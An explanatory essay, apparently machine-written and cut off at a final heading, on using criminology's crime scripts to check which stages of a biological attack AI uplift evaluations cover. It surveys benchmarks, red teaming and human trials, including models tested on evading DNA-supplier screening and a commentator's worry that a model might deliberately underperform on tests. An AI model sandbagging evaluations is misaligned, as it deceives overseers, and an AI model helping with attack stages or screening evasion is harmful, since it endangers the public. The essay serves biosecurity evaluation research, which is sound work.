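# Measuring AI uplift across every stage of a biological attack

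## What are crime scripts and AI uplift?

A crime script, an idea from criminology, describes an offence as the ordered steps an offender takes, from preparation to aftermath. AI uplift, an idea from people who test AI models, is how much more a person can do with an AI model than the same kind of person can do with other public tools, such as a search engine. Both ideas are used in biosecurity, where developers and outside researchers test whether a model could help someone carry out a biological attack. Many developers have committed to such testing, according to *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies. Most tests so far have examined laboratory knowledge and skill. An attacker would also have to do much outside a laboratory, such as choosing a target and avoiding notice, and researchers can use a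 crime script to check which of those steps the tests leave out.

### Where crime scripts come from

Derek Cornish, a criminologist at the London School of Economics, set out the idea of crime scripts in his 1994 paper *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*. He borrowed it from cognitive science, where a schema is a structure of knowledge that lets people make sense of a situation and act in it. In 1977, the psychologist Robert Abelson and the computer scientist Roger Schank described one kind of schema, the script, while working on how a computer might understand stories. Their favourite example was a restaurant visit, in which a customer enters, waits for a seat, gets the menu, orders, eats, pays and leaves. Early steps in a script make later ones possible. A script also has a cast, props and locations, as a play does.

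Cornish wanted scripts because different professions see different parts of the same crime. In the professional car theft that British police call "ringing", for example, thieves steal a car, conceal it, disguise it, market it and dispose of it. Police focus on detection, so they may study the disguise closely and collect much less of the information that would help prevent the theft. The same could easily happen in AI evaluation if the people who write the tests know laboratory science best.

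His remedy was a general template, the universal script, which he adapted from later work in cognitive science. It has nine functions, which Hutchings and Pastrana (2019), in *Understanding eWhoring*, a study of an online fraud, list in order:

1. preparation
2. entry
3. pre-condition
4. instrumental pre-condition
5. instrumental initiation
6. instrumental actualization
7. doing
8. post-condition
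9. exit

Preparation often happens away from the scene. At entry, the offender enters the setting, and during the pre-condition, they wait for suitable circumstances or create them. The three instrumental functions lead up to the main action, the "doing". The post-condition is the aftermath, and at the exit the offender leaves.

The labels are clumsy, and it isn't always obvious where an act belongs. They work best as a checklist. Offenders and investigators both tend to leave out the parts of a crime that seem dull or obvious, and an analyst who has to fill in all nine stages will notice when one is empty. Cornish expected the gaps to be mostly in preparation and aftermath.

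A script also allows more variation than the word suggests. Cornish pointed out that if each of the five scenes of ringing has two variants, there are 2⁵ = 32 routes to the same result, though nobody would bother with most of them. Offenders settle into a few that work and change them when something gets in the way. The method has spread well beyond car theft. *Crime scripting* (Dehghanniri and Borrion, 2021) reviewed more than 100 scripts published between 1994 and 2018.

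### A fraud, step by step

In business email compromise, someone with authority to make payments receives a message that appears to come from a superior and asks for an urgent transfer. Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the networking company Cisco, wrote this fraud out as a crime script in 2026, and the message comes fairly late in it. The first four steps are research, which includes identifying the victim, choosing whom to impersonate and settling on a pretext. The fraudster tailors the message at step five and delivers it at step six, and the victim decides whether to pay at step seven. If the victim pays, the fraudster still has to launder the money before anyone notices.

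*The democratisation of business email compromise fraud* (2026), also from Talos, describes the real case behind the example. The treasurer of a small volunteer-run association received emails from its chair requesting a bank transfer. The names were right and the sum was plausible, but the tone seemed slightly off, so the treasurer telephoned the chair, who knew nothing about the request. Talos was interested in how small the target was. Researching a target by hand takes time, and fraudsters used to spend that time on large organisations, where they could steal enough money to justify it. With AI they can research many small ones quickly. Talos infers this from one incident and some reasoning about the effort involved, and offers no direct evidence that this fraudster used a model. It is still a reasonable account of where AI would make a difference.

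Testing only whether a model can write a convincing payment request would cover step five of this fraud. It would miss the four steps where Talos says AI saves time, as well as the laundering. Other internet frauds also involve work beyond the deception itself. *Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet through crime scripts*, a 2023 review from the Australian Institute of Criminology, found that the scripts of different internet frauds share one element of the deception, communicating with the victim, and two outside it: recruiting enablers and using money mules, who pass stolen funds through their own accounts.

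Crime scripts are easily confused with the step-by-step models that security specialists use. The best known of these models is the cyber kill chain, which Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) developed at the defence company Lockheed Martin and described in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. According to AFCEA, a defence and communications association, they adapted it from the military's model of an attack in physical space. Packt's *What is an Intrusion Kill Chain?* lists its seven phases: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. These phases describe an intrusion into a computer network, so they fit payment fraud badly. A fraudster who writes from a plausible-looking address may never break into or install anything, and the laundering has no phase of its own. Talos considers the seven steps too rigid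 for many attacks.

In biosecurity, the sequence of stages leading to an attack is usually called a threat chain. Published threat chains divide the sequence in different ways, but they mostly follow the weapon from idea to use. A crime script follows the attacker, including whom they need, where they have to be, what might interrupt them and what they do afterwards. A threat chain can also include concealment or escape, but a designer who starts from the weapon is less likely to think of them.

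### Preventing crime by changing the circumstances

Cornish developed crime scripts for situational crime prevention, which changes the circumstances an offence needs rather than trying to change offenders. Its measures make an offence harder, riskier or less rewarding. A locked gate, for example, works on everyone, so nobody has to identify the offender first. Such measures depend on knowing in some detail how people commit the crime.

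The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 35*, part of a guide for crime analysts, reproduces a simplified version of Cornish's script for joyriding and sets a possible response beside each stage:

| Stage | What the offender does | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Gets tools, picks a co-offender | Control sales of certain equipment |
| Entering the setting | Goes into a parking lot | Barriers, attendants, fewer entrances |
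| Enabling conditions | Loiters without attracting notice | Cameras, regular patrols |
| Selecting the target | Passes over cars with alarms | Visible protection on tempting cars |
| Completing the theft | Gets in and starts the car | Alarms, immobilizers, clearer sight lines |
| Exiting the setting | Drives out | Attendants, exit barriers |
| Aftermath | Joyrides, then dumps or burns the car | Vehicle tracking, watching dumping sites |

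Someone who thinks of joyriding as "breaking into a car" will identify the stage in the fifth row and perhaps the one in the fourth. The offender has to complete every stage, so a defender can choose the ones that are easiest to block. The same reasoning applies to any kind of attack, but choosing where to intervene in a biological attack requires evidence about each stage.

Crime scripts fit biosecurity imperfectly in one respect. Cornish thought analysts should begin with specific instances of a specific crime, and he warned that measures based on generic scripts may miss what matters. But a detailed script of a biological attack would be a set of instructions, so publishing it would create an information hazard, a risk of harm from making true information public. Researchers therefore publish only broad stages, the level at which Cornish thought scripts least useful for prevention. Broad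 stages are good enough for finding out which parts of an attack nobody has tested, but they are a weaker basis for designing a particular safeguard.

### Uplift as a difference

Uplift is a counterfactual quantity. It compares what happens when people have a model with what would have happened had similar people done without it. In its simplest form,

uplift = (success rate with the model) − (success rate without it).

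The second term is the baseline, usually what participants achieve with internet search alone. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines harmful uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow.

A model can therefore answer a question correctly without providing uplift. In an invented example, researchers give two models a 100-question test on clock repair. They then ask three groups of 100 beginners to get stopped clocks running again. One group has search alone, and each of the other two has search plus one of the models.

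| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Clocks repaired with search alone | 40 | 40 |
| Clocks repaired with search and the model | 42 | 60 |
| Uplift, in percentage points | 2 | 20 |

Model A knows more about clocks but hardly helps. Perhaps beginners could have found its correct answers with a search, or can't act on them. Model B makes more mistakes but is better at working out what the beginner is looking at. We can see this only by comparing the groups of people, and with 100 people in each, Model A's two extra clocks could easily be due to chance.

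The choice of how to express the difference also matters. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer a ratio, U = HAI/H, where HAI is the performance of people with the AI and H is that of people without it. For Model B the ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. They suggest making studies large enough to detect the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, and give U ≥ 5 as an example. A model that raised success from 1% to 5% would meet that threshold. One that raised it from 40% to 80% would have a ratio of only 2, although it would add forty successes per hundred people, compared with four for the first model. When the baseline is zero the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a flag for a new capability. A small trial can produce this result by chance, because even if none of 20 people succeeds unaided, the true rate could be as high as about 14%. It is sensible to report both success rates so that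 readers can compute whichever measure they prefer.

It is also hard to keep AI out of the baseline group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, points out that search engines now have AI built in, and that people in the group without a model can use a commercial one at home. In the clock example, if a quarter of the search-only group used Model B anyway and gained as much from it as the people assigned to use it, the search-only group would repair 45 clocks instead of 40. The measured uplift would drop from 20 points to 15, making the model look safer than it is.

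Some researchers distrust the term "uplift." *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label because it implies an improvement, which the evidence does not always show. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls the notion poorly defined. It recommends measuring success in several ways at key points in a task and recording how participants used the AI, rather than giving a single yes-or-no verdict. This advice suits a crime script well because a single overall score can't show whether a model helped with every step or only one.

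### Three kinds of test, two kinds of stage

The Frontier Model Forum sorts most biological evaluations into three types by method. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. In expert red teaming, specialists question a model interactively, much as a determined adversary would, to see what harmful help they can get and how well its safeguards hold. A human uplift trial compares people who have a model with people who do not. Some trials take place in a laboratory. In others, which can be called whole-plan trials, participants write attack plans covering several stages, which experts grade but nobody carries out.

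Of the three methods, only the human trial measures uplift directly. Benchmarks involve no users, and red-team reports rarely include a baseline, as Vaccaro and colleagues observe. They propose adding a third group to the trials, in which the model works alone, to separate real collaboration from cases where the person merely passes on the model's output. Because trials can take months while new models keep coming out, they also propose a statistical model that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, so that researchers could reserve trials for spot checks and worrying cases. Fitting that statistical model requires many comparable trials, but they say the existing ones are too small and too inconsistent to compare.

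Any of these methods can be applied to any stage of an attack. Technical stages, such as production, depend mainly on science and laboratory work. Operational stages, such as target selection, deployment, concealment and evasion, depend mainly on planning and conduct. Nearly all of the payment fraud described above is operational, and Talos expects AI to help with it, so there is no general reason to assume that AI helps only with the technical stages.

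The line between the two is rough. Acquisition takes both scientific knowledge about what to get and practical skill in getting it, and deployment can also have a technical side. Concealment is the hardest to place in a sequence of stages, because an offender may have to keep it up from the first preparations until long after the main act.

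## How has a biological attack been divided into stages?

Crime scientists at University College London sorted the criminal uses of synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, by type of crime and type of offender, not by stage. *A Systematic Review of the Criminogenic Potential of Synthetic Biology* (Elgabry, Nesbeth and Johnson, 2020) screened 794 records and kept 15 studies. It identified in them 13 ways of exploiting the technology, 14 types of offender and eight types of crime, such as at-home drug manufacturing and genetic blackmail. None of the studies documented an actual offence, since six probed a system for weaknesses and nine were speculative.

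Elgabry and colleagues worked from the routine activity approach, a theory in which a crime happens when a motivated offender and a suitable target meet in an unguarded place. The theory covers only that moment. People who test AI models need a crime script, which covers a longer period, because an attacker would presumably ask a model most of their questions long before the attack.

Researchers in AI and biosecurity use other names for the idea behind a crime script, including biorisk chain, kill chain, risk chain and schema. None of the decompositions compared here works through Cornish's nine functions. The Bacterial Biothreat Schema, which covers both technical and operational stages, comes closest to a full crime script, but its designers started from research on bioterrorism and threat assessment, not criminology.

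### Chains that follow the weapon

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) gives a typical biorisk chain, taken from a 2020 paper by Sandberg and Nelson. The chain starts when someone forms a harmful intention, and the remaining steps follow the weapon. The intention develops into a biological idea, which becomes data, such as a genome. The data become a living artifact, which the person cultures, tests and finally disperses.

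Leaving out the choice of target is fine for some purposes. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) uses a similar seven-step chain, from intention to release, to show which steps an AI model for designing proteins might make easier. Such a model has little bearing on the choice of target, so the chain doesn't need that step. But people can ask a general-purpose chatbot about any part of a plan, including the choice of target.

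*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) covers chatbots and takes its kill chain from OpenAI's five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The analyst specifies the target, along with the actor and the vector, when defining a scenario, before the chain begins. In a real attack, the attacker would have to choose the target. The paper places the help from language models disproportionately at ideation and in the informational side of magnification. That may be right, but the chain has no stage for target selection or concealment, so there is nowhere to record help with either.

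*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) divides an attack into six stages: ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplification. It separates design from building and adds a last stage for increasing the attack's effect. It mentions some evasion, but only under acquisition, and an attacker would still have reasons to hide after acquiring the materials.

According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one AI developer's published risk model divides the requirements for harm into planning, circumvention of controls, materials and methods. The reviewers commend the company for publishing the model, but they think it reads more like a set of points for intervention than a causal pathway.

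### The Bacterial Biothreat Schema

The most detailed of these decompositions comes from the companies Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, built it as the skeleton for a new benchmark, because they thought existing ones neglected the operational side of an attack. It covers bacterial weapons only, and it has four levels:

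- A category is a broad domain of activity, such as production.
- An element is a component of a category.
- A task is a specific activity that contributes to an element.
- A query is a question an attacker might ask in order to complete a task.

A fifth level, the exact prompts that a tester would give a model, was left for later papers.

The researchers drafted a rough set of categories to be criticised. Ten biosecurity experts then reviewed it, looking especially for anything missing or misconceived. The experts' current and former employers include the FBI's Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate, the National Intelligence Council and the University of Maryland School of Medicine. Mixing investigators with microbiologists sensibly addresses Cornish's worry that each profession sees only part of a crime. The result was 9 categories and 27 elements.

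The same ten experts listed what an attacker would have to do for each element. After the researchers combined the lists and removed duplicates, 117 tasks remained. The experts marked each task as essential or merely helpful, and as technical, operational or both. They also noted whether each task depended on the agent, the objective or the route taken, and guessed how much a language model might help with it.

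Seven experts then wrote the queries with eight people who had little or no technical background in biology, included to imitate attackers without much training. At least three writers worked on each task, each aiming for roughly 5 to 15 questions. They produced 2,991 queries, about 26 per task, which the researchers cut to 1,361 (46%). The researchers deleted questions that were incomprehensible or easy to answer without AI, merged duplicates, and set aside questions that read more like finished prompts. They also removed questions about terrorism in general but kept them for possible use in other benchmarks.

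| Category | Elements | Tasks | Queries | Share of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon determination | 3 | 15 | 181 | 13.3% |
| Target selection | 2 | 7 | 91 | 6.7% |
| Agent determination | 2 | 8 | 133 | 9.8% |
| Acquisition | 5 | 24 | 279 | 20.5% |
| Production | 4 | 20 | 268 | 19.7% |
| Weaponization | 3 | 10 | 113 | 8.3% |
| Delivery and execution | 4 | 15 | 171 | 12.6% |
| Attack enhancement | 1 | 5 | 30 | 2.2% |
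| Operational security | 3 | 13 | 95 | 7.0% |
| Total | 27 | 117 | 1,361 | 100% |

The first category covers the decision whether to use a biological weapon. Ackerman and colleagues include it because they think access to a model could make attackers more confident of success, and so more likely to try. Most of the other lists have an early stage for intention or ideation, but few give it much content. Ackerman and colleagues give it more queries than they give delivery.

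Target selection, delivery and operational security together account for 357 queries, or 26% of the total. Acquisition and production account for 547, or 40%. These figures count questions, so they don't show which stages are most dangerous. One question might concern an obstacle that stops nearly every attacker, while thirty others might concern details that hardly matter.

Tasks that the experts thought AI could help with extensively went to five writers instead of three, so those tasks probably ended up with more queries. Each category's share of the queries therefore partly reflects the experts' original guess, and isn't independent evidence that AI matters most in a particular category.

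Editing probably removed more from the operational categories than from the others. The researchers had already told the experts to leave out tasks common to many kinds of terrorist attack, and they then removed general questions from the queries. Operational security has 11% of the tasks but only 7% of the queries (95), or about 7 queries per task compared with nearly 12 across the whole schema. Ackerman and colleagues do not report how many queries each category lost, so the cuts may not explain the whole gap.

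It is reasonable to leave general questions out of a biological benchmark, since they would make it partly a test of non-biological skills. But an attacker needs general help too. If a model were very good at ordinary planning and secrecy but no better than a search engine at anything specific to bacteria, the schema's queries would mostly fail to measure the help it could give.

Information hazards also limit what outsiders can learn from the schema. The researchers published the categories because they considered them too abstract to add anything to the existing literature. They restricted the ordered list of tasks to vetted users, since it could serve as a blueprint for an attack. After a separate review, they also withheld details of the last four categories, from weaponization to operational security. Those four contain 11 of the elements and 409 of the queries. This seems the right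 decision, but it means that other researchers can't judge whether the questions on delivery and concealment are good.

The schema also rests on weaker evidence than a script for car theft, a common crime that Cornish could draw on. As far as Ackerman and colleagues know, nobody on their team or among their experts has planned or carried out a biological attack, so they had to reason from past cases. They admit that a real attacker might find a route that none of them thought of.

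### CSET's pathway and RAND's risk chain

In *Anticipating Biological Risk*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Batalis (2024) divides the pathway into two phases to show policymakers where they could intervene. The planning phase runs from ideation through research planning, which can include designing or modifying a pathogen, to acquiring research funding. The physical phase covers acquiring materials and handling them, which includes production and weaponization. Release and further spread come at the end, and Batalis classes them as outcomes.

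The pathway includes most of the operational work within other steps. An attacker may choose a target during ideation and look into logistics during research planning. Concealment has no step of its own, though Batalis does consider that fear of being caught might deter an attacker during ideation. The pathway is probably arranged this way because it has to describe laboratory accidents as well as attacks. Scientists doing legitimate research have no target to choose and nobody to evade, and a pathogen that escapes from their laboratory has not been deployed.

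People who study AI and biosecurity often call the boundary between the two phases the digital-to-physical transition, the point at which a design on a screen becomes a real object. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, have tested AI agents at that boundary. The blog post *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026) introduces their report, *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide*, by Brady, Lee and colleagues.

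That RAND team also has a biological weapon risk chain, which draws on a 2023 report by Nelson and Rose for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. In *Report launch*, Nelson and Rose warned that without a calibrated understanding, people could either overstate the threat from AI or fail to recognise it. A chain can help with calibration, but only if readers know how much of it a given test covers. A result at the digital-to-physical boundary is evidence about that step, but gives little evidence about the stages before or after it.

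RAND also uses "risk chain" in a looser sense. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* describes a January 2026 workshop at which 22 participants worked in teams on different components of "the risk chain", including AI model capabilities and critical infrastructure. These components are parts of a system that defenders might strengthen, not stages that an attacker goes through in order.

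*Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* (Paskov, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which shares three contributors with the RAND report, cautions that the meaning of an evaluation result depends on design choices that evaluators often leave implicit. Which chain of stages to use is surely one of those choices.

### A criticism of the schema, and a rival list

In *BioVeil MATRIX*, Provatas, Self and colleagues (2026) consider the schema an important step towards realistic testing, but they call it "primarily task-centric". In their view, it lacks an account of misuse as a life cycle and an escalation rubric, meaning a scale for how far a model's answer goes from refusal towards workable help.

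The second complaint is true but a little unfair, because Ackerman and colleagues presented the schema as the first part of a larger project and left measurement to later papers. The first complaint is harder to accept. The nine categories run roughly from the decision to attack to the attack itself, which is a kind of life cycle, and the schema's designers had considered a stricter sequence and rejected it.

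Provatas and colleagues instead use ten headings: reconnaissance, ideation, knowledge extraction, experimental design, experimental protocol, scale-up, evasion, automation, deployment and post-event operations. Several of these describe what a user does with an AI system more than what an attacker does. Automation, for instance, could happen at any point. The list includes evasion and deployment, which many chains neglect, and what follows the attack, which has no heading in the schema. The schema's designers may have covered the aftermath under operational security, but they withheld the details of that category. Provatas and colleagues' list has no heading for target selection or acquisition. Its evasion heading is also narrower than the name suggests, since the example given concerns the screening of DNA orders, not hiding from investigators.

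The lists treat the main operational stages very differently:

| Source of the list | Target selection | Deployment | Concealment and evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* | No heading | Final step | No heading |
| *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* | Specified outside the chain | Final stage | No heading |
| *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* | No heading | Own stage | Partly inside acquisition |
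| Ackerman and colleagues | Own category | Own category | Own category, spanning all stages |
| Batalis | Inside ideation | An outcome | No separate step |
| Provatas and colleagues | No heading | Own heading | Own heading, narrowly defined |

Every list ends at or near some form of release. Only the schema treats both target selection and concealment as substantial work. An evaluator using almost any of the other lists could test every heading and still miss one or the other.

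### Loops and alternative routes

Ackerman and colleagues set out to make a "biothreat chain" but, after hearing from their experts, renamed it a "schema", which sounds less linear. Some elements normally come in order, but the process as a whole often doesn't, because it has feedback loops and many alternative pathways. Some choices also depend on each other. The choice of agent may affect the choice of target, or the other way round, and different ways of producing a weapon call for different kinds of secrecy.

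Batalis agrees that steps can backtrack, repeat or change order, but she presents them as a linear sequence for simplicity. She argues that the safeguards work whatever order the steps come in. This is convincing for her purpose, since a check on buying materials works the same way on a buyer's first attempt as on the fourth. It is less convincing for measuring uplift. Much of the help people get from a chatbot comes after something has gone wrong, and it may involve changing an earlier decision. Testers who ask a model one fresh question for each stage would miss this help.

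A risk model can also miss alternative routes. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the reviewers criticize the developer's risk model for giving only one pathway to harm when others may exist. The schema handles alternatives better, listing seven routes for a single element under acquisition, including one in which the attacker already has what they need and can skip the work. As in Cornish's car theft example, having several options at one step multiplies the possible routes through the whole crime.

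A model's average score across routes can understate the risk, because an attacker needs only one route that works. If a model gave useful help on one route out of seven and none on the other six, its average would be only about 14%. Reporting the best-supported route beside the average would avoid this problem, provided that the attacker could actually take that route.

Even the schema captures these connections only in part. Each query belongs to one task, each task to one element and each element to one category, so a question about how the choice of target limits the choice of agent has to go under one heading or the other. Some of the links are recorded in the experts' notes on which tasks depend on the agent, the objective or the route, but only vetted users can see most of these notes because they are attached to the tasks.

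## Which stages do current evaluations test?

Ackerman and colleagues designed their schema to correct three faults they saw in existing benchmarks. They were developing their own benchmark, so they weren't neutral, but their criticisms are specific enough to check against others' published evaluations.

### Three criticisms of existing benchmarks

Benchmark designers have mostly tried to cover as many topics as possible. Ackerman and colleagues argue that this produces thousands of scattered questions, with nothing to show which ones concern the same task. They imagine a model that fails 75% of the questions about practical know-how. If the 25% it answers correctly happen to add up to fairly complete instructions for one task, the model is more dangerous than its score suggests. A high score can also overstate the danger, though they don't discuss this, because a model could score 90% and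 still fail the one question about a step that every route requires.

Scattered questions can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose 20 of 100 questions depend on one skill. A new model that improves only at that skill could gain up to 20 points, and readers would mistake the gain for broad progress.

Ackerman and colleagues also object that benchmarks don't distinguish between attackers of different ability. They think the questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a 2024 benchmark with 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, are weighted towards sophisticated threats. A state laboratory might ask a model about cutting-edge techniques, while a small group of extremists would ask much more basic questions. Ackerman and colleagues consider attackers with little skill especially important, because they are more likely to try, have more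 to gain from help and can still do serious damage. These attackers are also the hardest to test for, since a beginner with bad intentions asks much the same questions as a student.

As a crime script would lead us to expect, Ackerman and colleagues' remaining criticism is that existing benchmarks don't appear to cover important non-biological parts of the threat well. These include target selection, operational security and the use of social manipulation to make an attack worse. They report that in their earlier experiments, models sometimes gave "large amounts of operational assistance". They can't describe those experiments because of non-disclosure agreements and the sensitivity of the material, so outsiders can't check the most direct evidence that operational help matters.

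### Benchmarks of technical steps

In 2024, evaluators commonly tested models with multiple-choice questions, but now they also give models tasks to carry out. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that can run software and use other tools, on three tasks: designing DNA, getting an order past the checks that DNA suppliers run on customers' requests, and writing the program for a laboratory robot.

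Liu and colleagues chose tasks that correspond to steps on one path towards obtaining a hazardous DNA sequence. They recommend this approach generally, because testing successive steps lets an evaluator start to estimate whether a model could complete the whole path. The approach answers the complaint about scattered questions well, at least for the part of the path they cover.

The study ran eight models ten times on each task and compared them with biologists who had doctorates or equivalent experience and worked without AI. All the models beat the median expert on all three tasks. The experts' average scores, out of a possible 1, were 0.33 for design, 0.22 for supplier checks and 0.20 for the robot task. Some models got perfect scores on the design and robot tasks. They did worse on supplier checks, for which no published method exists, and three of the newer models refused that task every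 time.

The comparison with experts probably makes the models look better than they are. All three tasks involve programming, where the experts most consistently fell behind. The experts also had at most five hours per task and earned $200 for each one they finished, and a real attacker would presumably try harder. However, the robot results held up in a real laboratory. In three runs, a model wrote the robot's program, a human assistant passed back any error messages, and the robot assembled the DNA correctly.

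None of these tasks tests the operational stages. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the three tasks don't even cover every step of their own chain. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, a summary from the biosecurity organisation where most of the team works, calls the benchmark "a narrow slice" of what someone would need to acquire and deploy a dangerous pathogen. The task on supplier checks involves a kind of evasion, but it belongs to the acquisition stage and provides no evidence about whether a model could help someone avoid investigators.

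RAND's 2026 tests of agents at the digital-to-physical boundary cover similar ground.

A developer's full set of tests is broader than a single benchmark, but it can still cover only biology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a serious outside assessment, entirely about biology, of the model that OpenAI released on 17 November 2026. SecureBio used five benchmarks of biological knowledge. On the one covering practical problems in virology, the model scored about 61%, compared with 21.6% for human experts. SecureBio also tested whether the model could rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, and repeated the task on supplier checks. It measured how often the model refused hazardous questions, and had virologists question the model by hand.

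With OpenAI's external filters switched off, the first version that SecureBio tested refused only 2.1% of requests in the task on supplier checks. Earlier models had refused all of them in similar conditions. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every request. A set of tests like this one would not have revealed that a model had become more willing to help with concealment or target selection.

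Adding more stages would not be easy on the current schedule. SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November. Evaluators who wanted to include operational stages would need to have the tests ready before they got access to the model.

### OpenAI's tests of ideation and release

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, which are reports on the safety of a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the biology evaluations for "High" capability from those for "Critical" capability. In its earlier card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI explained that High concerns a novice pursuing a known pathogen, while Critical concerns an expert pursuing a new one. OpenAI also considers how the main obstacles would differ for lone attackers, non-state groups, state programmes, insiders and autonomous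 AI agents.

This largely answers the complaint that evaluators ignore differences between attackers. OpenAI also states that it looks at uplift across the full threat pathway, concentrating on the bottlenecks that experts identify. But a threat model describes what a developer is worried about, which may include stages it doesn't test. Concentrating on bottlenecks is sensible as long as the experts who identify them know about more than laboratory work.

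OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for biological and chemical capabilities. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the model's card, notes that scores fell slightly from earlier results on the High-level biology tests and rose a little on the Critical-level tests. Mowshowitz worries that the model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it, but describes this as a general worry about such models, and the biology results show no specific evidence of it. Such behaviour would affect tests of any stage.

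The card includes several biology evaluations that are new or unusual. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, picks out four:

- In Bio-Probe, the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI used 21 unpublished results from seven academics.
- In EUREKA-Bench, the model develops new methods for prediction problems in computational biology, and OpenAI scores accuracy and novelty separately.
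- In a simulation by Sequitur Research, the model carries out weeks of laboratory work on harmless organisms without further guidance. The simulated facility is well equipped, and OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying.
- In a pilot exercise, two experts in pandemic science tried to draw dangerous ideas out of a version of the model with no safeguards.

Only the pilot exercise directly tests a stage outside laboratory science and computation. The experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialised knowledge looking for a dangerous idea to pursue. They concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". That is mildly reassuring, but it is the judgement of two people, and leading experts may find it hard to question a model as a beginner would. OpenAI withheld the specific findings because publishing them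 could draw attention to harmful ideas, so we can't tell whether the experts' scenarios went beyond ideation, for example to targets or methods of release.

OpenAI has also tested later stages. Its system card for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, describes a trial that randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions with the internet, with GPT-4o, or with a version of GPT-4o that wouldn't refuse. The questions covered all five stages of OpenAI's chain, from ideation to release, though those stages leave out target selection and concealment. Some testing had therefore gone beyond the laboratory before Ackerman and colleagues wrote. Trials that grade whole attack plans also cover stages beyond the laboratory.

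### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most substantial evidence from human participants on a technical stage concerns production. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week randomized trial, run in the summer of 2025, of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Of the participants, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 could use the internet, but AI models were blocked.

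Participants had four hours of training in using AI models before the researchers assigned them to groups. They then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a laboratory virus. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

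| Outcome | With AI models | Internet alone | Ratio | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, everyone | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | 0.025 |

(P is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the AI group if the models made no difference.)

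Hong and colleagues found no uplift on the main outcome, where the difference was about −1.4 percentage points. The result for regular attenders passes the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, but I am cautious about it because it is one of several comparisons. People also decided whether to keep attending after the researchers had assigned the groups, so the two sets of attenders may differ in other ways.

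With only nine successes in total, the trial's estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, and this one had fewer than a third of that. The result is evidence against very large effects, such as the fivefold increase that Vaccaro and colleagues gave as an example of a worrying threshold, at least for these models and these participants.

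Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial. Their best estimate was that the AI group's success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times that of the comparison group, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They then divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these, more of the AI group than of the comparison group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so the results are far from independent. Still, the pooled estimate and the step counts both suggest a modest benefit.

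Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI models became less convinced that the models were helping, while participants without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

The trial covers the production stage of an attack and a little of the knowledge needed for acquisition. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, so participants did not have to buy anything without attracting suspicion or hide eight weeks of work from colleagues or neighbours.

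### Where the novices went wrong

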